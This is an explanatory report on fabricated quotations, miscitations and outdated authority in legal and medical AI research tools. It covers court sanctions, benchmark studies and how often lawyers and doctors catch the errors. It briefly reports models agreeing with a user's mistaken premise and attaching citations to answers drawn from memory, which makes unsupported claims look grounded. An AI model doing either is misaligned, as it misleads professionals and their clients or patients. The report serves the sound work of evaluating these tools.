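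On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to explain. He replied that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked in the same file for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief, which contained two of the same false quotations. Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not properly verified them. He had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined, and this was the first time he had used CoCounsel for an appeals brief.

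The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for his work on the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. It also locked his briefs and ordered a new lawyer to file new ones, which delayed Farris's appeal. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, and it cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when warning lawyers about tools from trusted providers.

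The opinion does not establish which part of CoCounsel failed. The program drafted from uploaded documents, and it is unclear whether it also searched Westlaw's case law. If it did not, the quotations may have come from the model's training, even though lawyers associate the product with retrieval.

Invented quotations from real cases are not unique to CoCounsel. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded a former federal prosecutor whose AI-drafted brief quoted phrases that appear nowhere in the decisions it cited. It also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The judge noted that the brief's legal arguments were nonetheless valid, so a reader who knew the law well might not have suspected a problem. The order does not name the AI tool, so it is not evidence about retrieval products.

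*Farris* shows that a professional legal product can contribute invented quotations to a brief. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with CoCounsel. Judges may also have missed other bad filings, and lawyers may have corrected bad drafts before filing them. The growing count of court decisions on AI fabrications has the same gaps. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a representative sample of drafts. They could then compare every quotation with its source, allowing for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes.

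## Real sources cited for claims they do not support

A miscitation is a real source cited for a claim it does not support, whether or not the claim is true. The checks that catch invented sources and quotations miss this error.

### How miscitations arise

One cause is a search that returns a near match. Magesh and colleagues asked the legal tools about the equity clean-up doctrine. This doctrine lets a court with power over the equitable part of a dispute, such as a request for an injunction, also decide the legal part, such as a claim for money. Lexis+ AI instead described the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies relief to anyone who has acted unfairly or in bad faith in the matter. It cited *EEOC v. Recruit U.S.A.* (1991), a federal appeals case that discusses only clean hands.

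The two doctrines have similar names and concern the same courts, which probably caused the search error. Lexis+ AI had given a fair definition of the wrong doctrine, so a lawyer who skimmed the case would have found language that matched the answer. In another example, the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal prosecutions. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The researchers estimated that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's.

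A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then attach a retrieved link. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by planting false facts. For example, they would change a stadium's opening date from 1982 to 2005 throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. A model that still replied "1982" had used its memory instead of the passages.

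Six small open models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable cases. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation. The rates depend on how implausible the planted fact was. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the planted date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

The planted facts made the passages conflict with the model's memory. Normally the two would agree, and the cited passage would support the answer even though the model had not used it. Answering from memory becomes dangerous when the law or a medical guideline has changed since the model's training. This may explain why Ask Practical Law AI treated the undue burden standard as current law while citing three articles that discussed its end.

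There is some evidence of how a model can cite a source without using it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Amplifying the relevant parts of the network by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes in this model. The main experiment used one small model and single-fact questions, so larger commercial systems may work differently.

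The software may also add citations in a second pass, as Magesh and colleagues suspect Westlaw's tool did. When they asked about the clean-up doctrine, the tool stated and cited the rule correctly, then added an uncited exception for cases in which the facts behind the equitable claim are not proven. The researchers found the exception's wording in the search results below the answer, in a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

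In the sample the researchers labeled, the tool never cited a case with a red KeyCite flag, though it sometimes discussed such cases. This fits their theory that the software suppressed flagged citations but left the claims in place. But they could not inspect the software, and a model told to leave out flagged cases as it wrote could produce the same pattern. In either design, removing or flagging the claim along with its citation would be safer.

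### Answers that contradict their own sources

Ask Practical Law AI sometimes found the right article and then contradicted it. One answer concerned the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for some wrongs by its employees. The tool wrote that the government can be sued for certain intentional wrongs by law enforcement officers only if the officers were acting in their capacity to search, seize evidence or make arrests. The article it cited says the wrong need not occur during any of these activities, and refers to the 2013 Supreme Court decision *Millbrook v. United States*. A lawyer who relied on the answer could wrongly tell a prisoner assaulted by guards that the government was immune.

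According to another answer, courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could bar a person under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun. The cited article described a federal ban on possessing a gun, but added that the Fifth Circuit's federal appeals court had held the ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The citation was wrong because the article contradicted the answer, even though the tool's conclusion is now much closer to the law. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling in June 2024, about two months after the test.

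In both cases the search had worked and the error came from the model. The sources were also editors' explanations, which should be easier to summarize than court opinions. Legal tools sometimes report the opposite of what a court ruled. The study counts only correct answers as misgrounded, so its count leaves out errors like these. Measuring the full miscitation rate requires checking every claim against its cited source.

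### How researchers measure support

To measure support, researchers pair each claim in an answer with its cited source and have an expert or a language model judge whether the source supports the claim. They can report the result per claim or per answer, as with error rates.

Many claims are only partly supported. In one test described below, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quotation it attached supported the drug, dose and purpose, but did not mention 12 weeks.

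Suppose a judge reviews four answers containing 20 claims:

| Answer | Claims | Fully supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |

The sources fully support 16 of the 20 claims (80%) and at least partly support 19 (95%). But only answer A has full support for every claim, so the answer-level support rate is 25%. If partial support is enough, answers B and C also pass, and the rate rises to 75%.

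The result also depends on how much text the judge sees, since a claim may fail when checked against a short quotation but pass when checked against the whole document. Some tests also accept support from any source in the answer, so they miss citations attached to the wrong sentence. If a test leaves out uncited claims, a tool can improve its score by citing less.

### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking medical references, to test seven language models on 800 questions. SourceCheckup split the models' responses into statements and checked them against the cited sources, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. (This study is separate from NOHARM, whose lead author is also named Wu.)

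Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures describe an older generation of models.

The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, about half of all responses would contain at least one even if responses averaged only two statements each (1 − 0.7² = 51%). The responses were presumably longer, so a minority of them must have contained many of the unsupported statements.

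Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), in which four of the researchers describe an earlier version of the work, explains the method in more detail. The questions came from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on Reddit's medical advice forum. A statement counted as supported if any source in the same response backed it, which is a generous rule because that source did not have to be the one cited for the statement.

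Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements to test whether GPT-4 could act as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than they agreed with each other. The result is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because a consensus is less affected by individual doctors' mistakes and so is easier to match than a single doctor's opinion.

The earlier version includes two clear miscitations by GPT-4 with retrieval. The model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited found no support for that assumption. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic machines, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Questions from Reddit produced the worst results, with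 only 30% of GPT-4's answers fully supported. Stanford HAI suggests that patients may therefore get less reliable references than doctors.

### Newer models quoting clinical guidelines

Newer models rarely cite a completely irrelevant passage when the search has supplied the right material, but they often add details that their quotations do not support. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether they supported the claims.

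The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds partly supported claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Fully supported by its quotation | Supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
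| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 quoted accurately but often quoted too little, as in the aspirin example. Its sentences also tended to be longer than GPT-5.4's, which left more to support, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. Haiku 4.5 scored low because many of its claims had no genuine quotation, and these count as failures in every column even if the guidelines supported them. Among its claims with a genuine quotation, 44.1% were fully supported.

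The 14 models made 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation. The quotations fully supported 55% of these claims, partly supported 43%, and gave no support to 1.7%. Only two claims contradicted their quotations. Most of the partly supported claims are poor evidence of miscitation because the rest of the support was usually in the same material, although a clinician who could see only the quotation would have had to look for it.

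In about 6% of the claims, the model overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must", or applied it to too broad a group of patients. Longer quotations would not fix these errors as easily as the more common ones. Their share is small, but they would worry me more at the bedside, where they could change treatment.

The judge seems reliable. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.858 and 0.810, compared with 0.853). However, the conditions favored the models because every question had an answer in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotations for every point in a claim, support improved for most models, but a gap remained.

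In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) report much lower support. Four models answered 500 biomedical questions using PubMed abstracts. When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27% to 41% of their sentence-citation pairs passed. Giving the models the correct documents improved their answers but did little for their citations, which suggests that better search alone would not solve the problem.

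These rates deserve less weight than those of Zhang and colleagues because Ma and colleagues used as their judge a DeBERTa model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tried a similar judge on their planted facts. For one model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the stated fact, while 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages did. A good judge should have separated the two groups easily, but this one scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, it rated the answers from memory as better supported.

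Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks fail because a model answers from memory and picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can happen in ordinary use, but it cannot explain this result because the researchers had removed the original fact from every passage. A simpler explanation is that the judge was bad at noticing a changed date, and three other judges of the same type did no better.

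### The retrieve-then-verify study

A model can reach the same conclusion as experts without giving reasons that a checker can trace to the source. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in a trial's methods that could distort its results. The models received the text of each trial report, answered a standard set of questions and briefly explained each answer. Human reviewers had already assessed the same trials for a systematic review.

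The researchers used retrieval to check the answers rather than to write them. For each answer, a keyword search found the five most relevant passages in the trial report. GPT-5 then judged whether the passages supported the answer, contradicted it or did not address it, or whether the question was out of scope. The study counts an answer as a hallucination if those passages do not support it, so, unlike under the Stanford definition, a true answer can count as a hallucination.

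The passages supported only 60% to 65% of answers, although the models usually agreed with the human reviewers. Agreement was 90% to 98% in the abstract, after merging similar ratings such as "yes" and "probably yes", and 78% to 98% across the five areas of bias in the detailed results. GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers on the overall verdict for every trial, but the rate of support was about 37 percentage points lower.

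These results do not show that a third of the answers were invented. The support rate rose substantially as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five, so some evidence was probably in parts of the report that the judge never saw. Some answers may also have rested on information missing from the report, which no passage can confirm. A trial report would not normally state its own overall risk of bias, so that verdict has to be inferred.

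Another weakness is that GPT-5 judged its own answers along with those of the other models. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, it classified many more answers as out of scope. The study is better evidence that accuracy and support need separate tests than of any particular hallucination rate. Liang and colleagues also found that setting GPT-5 to minimal reasoning reduced support for its answers from 65.5% to 55.9% and its accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%.

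### The missing rate for clinical products

A limited web search in December 2026 found no study that checks, claim by claim, whether the references given by OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI or similar products support their answers. The miscitation rates of these products therefore appear to be unmeasured, at least in public. The audit of 4,979 OpenEvidence references by Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the answers, and the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues compared whole answers, not individual claims.

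Rates from research systems cannot fill this gap. OpenEvidence searches a much larger literature than the four guidelines Zhang and colleagues used, so it has more chances to retrieve a near match. It may also have better safeguards than a general-purpose model with a prompt.

Physicians could estimate the share of claims that the cited articles support to within about five percentage points by checking only 400 claims, each from a different answer. They would need the full text of the articles, many of which are behind paywalls, and time to read them.

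## Misread, outdated and inapplicable authority

A tool can find the right document and still get its ruling, status or scope wrong. These errors are harder to catch than an irrelevant citation because the document is about the subject of the question. Magesh and colleagues published 20 examples of hallucinations from their 2024 test, most of which involve a misreading. They chose the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

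### Rulings stated backwards

In four of the examples, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided. One concerned *Robers v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court considered how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud owed the banks. The law reduces the debt by the value of any part of the property that the banks get back. According to the tool, *Robers* established that a lender who receives the house securing the loan has received part of the loan money. The Court held that the "property" was the money the banks had lost, and that receiving the house did not return any of it. If a house lost value after the bank took it and before the bank sold it, the borrower would owe more under the Court's rule than under the tool's version.

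Another example involved *Doo v. Packwood* (1968), a California case about a covenant that barred anyone from running a grocery store in a building. The tool described the covenant as potentially inequitable and unenforceable, but the appeals court had reversed the trial court's finding that it was unenforceable. The tool made the same mistake with *Chizmar v. Mackie*, presenting a trial court's ruling on emotional damage as the view of the Alaska Supreme Court, which had reversed it. Appeals courts usually describe the ruling under review before they assess it, which may explain both errors.

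A lawyer could catch the *Doo* error by reading the outcome of the case. But the *Robers* error concerns the meaning of one phrase, so the lawyer would need to find the paragraph that interprets it. The misdescribed rulings in *Farris* show that errors like these also reach court.

### A party's words reported as the court's

Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a dispute over virtual property in the online game Second Life, had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game. Because the tool's wording closely follows the opinion, software that compares quotations with their sources would probably miss the error. A reader would have to open the passage to see that Linden, rather than the court, had recognized those rights.

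In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* (2023), the defendant argued that a federal statute was unconstitutional, and the Tenth Circuit appeals court rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognized the statute as unconstitutional. A lawyer would have to read past the summary of the argument to the court's answer to notice the error.

### Courts in the wrong order

According to one answer from Westlaw's tool, *Davis v. State*, a 2017 decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court, reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision about wrongs by federal officers. A state court cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law, so an American lawyer should find this suspicious without looking anything up. Someone without legal training could search *Davis* for "Millbrook", which does not appear in it.

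Other errors about which ruling takes precedence are harder to spot. Federal appeals courts normally decide cases in three-judge panels, and a larger group of the same court's judges, sitting "en banc", can overrule a panel. In a case about the interest on lawyers' trust accounts, Westlaw's tool presented a panel's ruling as the Ninth Circuit's position, although the en banc court had overruled it. Both opinions have the same name and come from the same court, so a lawyer would need the dates or a citator to tell which one is still good law.

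In one answer, Lexis+ AI wrongly said that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on what an employee must prove to show retaliation for taking medical leave. It cited the controlling appeals decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen* (2023), but treated older, conflicting trial court rulings as if they had equal weight. The citations were all real, so a lawyer would have to compare the courts and dates to see that *Lapham* had settled the question.

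### An overruled rule given as good law

Asked about searches of cars, Lexis+ AI wrote that police may make a limited search for a driver's wallet if the driver cannot produce identification. It explained that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search without a warrant, and it cited *People v. Lopez*. *Lopez* is the decision in which the California Supreme Court overruled *Arturo D.*

A citator would show a warning for *Arturo D.*, but the answer cites *Lopez*. A lawyer who checked only *Lopez* in the citator would presumably see a favorable signal, as with the abortion case that Lexis+ AI linked to in its answer on undue burden. To catch the error, the lawyer would have to read *Lopez* or look up *Arturo D.* separately.

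### Causes and remedies

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved, then assigned it one or more likely causes. In the table, the first figure is the share of the tool's hallucinations to which a cause contributed. The figure in parentheses is that share multiplied by the tool's hallucination rate, which gives an approximate share of all 202 questions.

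| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% (8%) | 20% (7%) | 34% (6%) |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% (6%) | 23% (8%) | 34% (6%) |
| Reasoning error | 28% (5%) | 61% (20%) | 49% (8%) |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% (1%) | 0% | 3% (under 1%) |

As a share of all questions, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw had similar rates of poor retrieval and inapplicable authority. The first figures make Lexis+ AI's search look much worse because they are shares of each tool's hallucinations, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated about half as often. Reasoning errors account for nearly all of the difference in the tools' hallucination rates.

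The researchers partly guessed at the causes, because they could not see which passages the model had received. The published agreement between graders covers only the overall labels, so it does not show how consistently two people would assign the causes.

Even so, the distinction matters when fixing a tool. If retrieval is poor, the tool needs a better search, perhaps one that identifies the legal issue before looking for cases. A more capable model alone would help little if the search never found the right case. Users can sometimes help by rewording the question.

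To avoid citing authority from the wrong court or period, a tool needs a database that stores each passage with its court, date and later treatment, so the software can filter or rank on those fields. Filtering alone is not enough, because a citator's warning is only a rough signal. Discarding every flagged case would remove some good law, but if they were all kept, the model would have to identify which points are still valid.

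In a reasoning error, the model has already retrieved the right text, so a larger library or a better search won't help. The options are a stronger model, shorter answers, or a second check that compares each claim with its source. That check is hard to automate. The benchmark paper *Legal Hallucination* found that its best citation-checking agent reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched case names, but struggled with misquotations and misrepresented content. The agent also found several citation errors in briefs filed before lawyers had language models, so lawyers evidently make some of these mistakes on their own.

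### Judging a claim by its legal warrant

A single hallucination rate gives a developer little idea of which remedy to try. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a more detailed test. They write it as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant if the authority:

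- exists
- applies in that context
- is current on the date of the analysis
- has the legal status that the answer gives it
- supports the claim.

The test covers only claims that could change what a user does, such as a statement about a filing deadline. A separate score measures whether the system responded suitably. Depending on the question, a suitable response might be to answer, narrow the answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or decline.

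In the main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool might answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real, current and about appeal deadlines, but it sets the ordinary 30-day limit, and Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who received the tool's answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

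For a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each. For each question, one answer stated a default rule, one refused, and one gave only what the law supported, with conditions. They divided the 18 answers into 42 claim-authority pairs. The table counts the labels they published for whole answers.

| Type of answer | Invents no source and stays on topic | Has full warrant | Responds suitably |
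|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The refusals have warrant because the few claims they contain are true, but they fail on response because each leaves out something the user could safely have been told. The only default answer that passes is about an appeal between private parties, where the 30-day rule does apply.

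These counts are not error rates, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers to fit the three patterns, and they acknowledge that the pilot evaluates no real system. The existence test is also very lenient. One default answer gives a 30-day deadline for a housing claim without naming a source, and it passes because it contains no invented source. The pilot shows that an answer can pass the usual citation checks and still mislead, but the Stanford examples had already shown this with real products.

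### The test applied to *Arturo D.*

Lexis+ AI's answer about car searches is a good test of the proposal because it cites one case, *Lopez*, and relies on the rule from another, *Arturo D.* The results below assume the question concerned California law.

| Test | *People v. Lopez* | *Arturo D.* |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Yes | Yes |
| Applies in California | Yes | Yes |
| Is current | Yes | No, overruled |
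| Has the status claimed | Yes | No, presented as good law |
| Supports the claim | No, rejects the rule | Yes |

The answer fails whichever case the grader chooses, but the failure looks like a miscitation with *Lopez* and like outdated law with *Arturo D.* Taranukhin and Shwartz want benchmarks to report each kind of failure separately, so graders would need a firm rule for choosing the authority to make their totals comparable.

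The proposal gives the same overall verdict as the Stanford scheme, which counts this answer as a hallucination, but it also records what went wrong. The Stanford researchers had to explain that in writing for each example. The proposal would add more to automated tests that compare one sentence with one source. *Lopez* presumably includes the fact that the court in *Arturo D.* upheld the search, so a checker could approve a sentence saying so and miss that the rule is no longer good law.

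Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They say their proposal would be less urgent if the extra labels rarely changed systems' rankings or apparent faults. They have not yet tested this on real systems, and doing so seems well worth the time.

### Superseded guidelines

The closest medical equivalent of an overruled case is a guideline that a newer edition has replaced. Giving a model the new edition helps, but its answer may still not fully reflect the change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations. The study gave 14 models each old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and used GPT-5 to grade the responses.

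The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the revision in 98.0% of cases and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but it fully incorporated the change in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5% on the same measures. A minor omission can keep an answer from counting as full incorporation. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full incorporation in about 22% of cases but was clinically wrong in only about 8%, so most of its incomplete answers were still clinically correct.

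The smaller model kept outdated content in 5.9% of its responses. An instruction to prioritize the revised evidence reduced this to 4.3% but did not significantly improve full incorporation. The setup resembles a retrieval tool whose index contains both editions of a guideline, except that the researchers always supplied the right passages. A commercial tool could also fail to find the new edition, though it may do better if its index leaves out the old one.

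Outdated values also turned up in a test based on four European heart guidelines. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against retrieved guideline passages. Over repeated runs, the smaller model flagged 606 claims, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

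| Reason for the flag | Claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 |
| Departure based on another source | 50 |
| Mismatch between guideline versions | 37 |

Version mismatches were therefore 6% of all flags, or 10% after excluding the checker's own mistakes. The model had no documents when it wrote the answers, so these figures don't measure how often a retrieval tool gives outdated advice. The study is more useful as a test of second checks, the remedy suggested above for reasoning errors. Checking and rewriting reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%. But fewer than half of the flags were true hallucinations, and the rewriting step introduced 17 of the 49 remaining genuine errors.

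### Retracted papers

Journals withdraw, or retract, papers because of serious error or misconduct, but copies and citations remain in circulation. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They first used keywords from each paper to ask every tool for an overview and a list of relevant articles. The research tool SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases. Claude, Perplexity and two other research tools, Consensus and ScienceOS, each did so in 6 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3 and Microsoft Copilot in 2.

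The researchers then asked for a summary of each paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 handled all five tasks correctly for eight papers. None of the three research tools did so for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that miss recent retractions. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

The ranking of the tools is much less certain than the existence of the problem. Because there were only 15 papers, SciSpace's result is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 79%, and Copilot's with about 2% to 40%. A tool could also score well on the overviews by failing to find the paper. OpenEvidence, which the researchers analyzed separately because it covers only some of the papers, did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions. We would expect this pattern if it often left the papers out without recognizing why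 they were unsafe.

The results of *AI misuse of retracted literature* are similarly ambiguous. The study put 93 questions drawn from retracted stem cell papers to three general chatbots. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind a question, so weaker recall may partly explain DeepSeek's low count.

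Models do not reliably remember retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly said that the paper had not been retracted. A retrieval tool does not need to rely on memory, because services such as Crossref and PubMed record retractions, and software can check every reference against those records before displaying it. Citing retracted papers should therefore be among the easiest errors in this section to prevent.

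Warning users that a paper was retracted is often better than removing it. The 15 papers included a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet that was retracted and then republished with a corrected analysis. A doctor who asked about the trial would need to know about both versions.

### Wrong patients and overstated evidence

A tool can cite a real, current medical source and still mislead by applying it to the wrong patients or overstating its advice. A trial in adults with severe disease may not apply to children or to mild cases. Guidelines also grade their advice. The European heart guidelines, for example, rate the strength of each recommendation (its class) and the quality of the evidence for it (its level). If a tool turns "may be considered" into "is recommended", the citation will be genuine and the treatment correct, but the doctor will be too confident in the treatment.

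The clearest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose models overstated a recommendation or applied it too broadly in about 6% of claims with a genuine quotation. Zeng and colleagues found that old guidance was especially likely to persist when a revision changed a recommendation's strength or scope. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of responses when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when the eligible population had expanded and 9.2% when it had narrowed, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. A small change in wording probably makes a model less likely to drop the old version.

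Neither study tested a product that doctors use. None of the clinical studies described here reports how often OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI applies evidence to the wrong patients or treats a weak study as strong. To catch such an error, a doctor would have to compare the patient with the study's eligibility criteria and check how the guideline graded the evidence. A short summary with a link may omit both the criteria and the grade.

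## Whether professionals catch the errors

An error in an AI answer does little harm if someone corrects it before anyone relies on it. Sellers and courts tell users to check what the tools produce, so the number of errors that reach a client or patient depends on how well people check. Far fewer researchers have measured how well people check than have measured the tools' error rates.

### The cost of checking

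*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, lists ways to catch each kind of legal mistake. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist with one search. The group's free software compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. To learn whether a court has overturned a case, a lawyer needs a citator, which usually requires a paid subscription. The only way Hicks offers to catch a real case that doesn't support the claim is to read the case carefully.

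In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a judge appointed as special master to handle part of the dispute found that about nine of the 27 legal citations in a ten-page brief were wrong in some way, according to a report in the AI Incident Database that quotes the finding. At least two of the authorities did not exist. Looking up the citations would have caught those two and perhaps a few garbled references, but someone would have had to read the sources to find the rest.

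*Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, an article by Clio, which now sells the research assistant Vincent, says that checking a claim against its linked source takes seconds in many cases. That is realistic for confirming that a passage exists or that it concerns a different subject, but far too optimistic for an error like the one about *Robers*, which depended on the meaning of a single phrase.

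The wrong answers look like the right ones, so a lawyer has to check them all. At five minutes each, checking 200 answers would take nearly 17 hours. That could still save time, since the lawyers in the Vals study needed about 23 minutes to answer each question themselves.

### How many errors get through

The expected number of bad answers that survive checking is

N × h × (1 − d)

where N is the number of answers, h is the share that contain an error and d is the share of those bad answers that the user catches. Suppose a firm asks 200 questions in a year. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the Stanford questions, so take h = 0.17, which gives 34 bad answers. If the firm's lawyers catch 80% of them, then 200 × 0.17 × 0.2 = 6.8, or about seven, get through.

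The 80% is an assumption. None of the legal tests described above measured d, and the result depends heavily on it. The table also includes the 33% error rate of Westlaw's tool.

| Share caught (d) | Errors that get through, h = 17% | Errors that get through, h = 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 59 |
| 50% | 17 | 33 |
| 80% | 7 | 13 |
| 95% | 2 | 3 |

The first row roughly describes a firm that checks only whether cited cases exist, if one bad answer in ten cites a nonexistent case. To catch 80% of all bad answers, the firm's lawyers would also have to catch about 78% of the answers that misuse real sources.

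These figures overstate the harm somewhat because the Stanford questions were hard and some of the uncaught errors would be correct statements of law with a bad citation. But a better tool may not help as much as expected. By the same formula, if the error rate fell by half, to 8.5%, and lawyers, checking less carefully, caught only 60% of the errors, about seven would still get through.

### Law students with a retrieval tool

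The best controlled evidence on legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial first released as a working paper in March 2025. The researchers gave 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan six assignments that a junior associate might receive, including a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement and a motion. Each student completed two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool then owned by vLex. OpenAI built o1-preview to work through a problem at length before answering, but the model did not have Vincent's legal library.

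The researchers found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent, four in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes these as made-up facts. That definition is narrower than Stanford's, and the counts may leave out real cases that students misread or misapplied.

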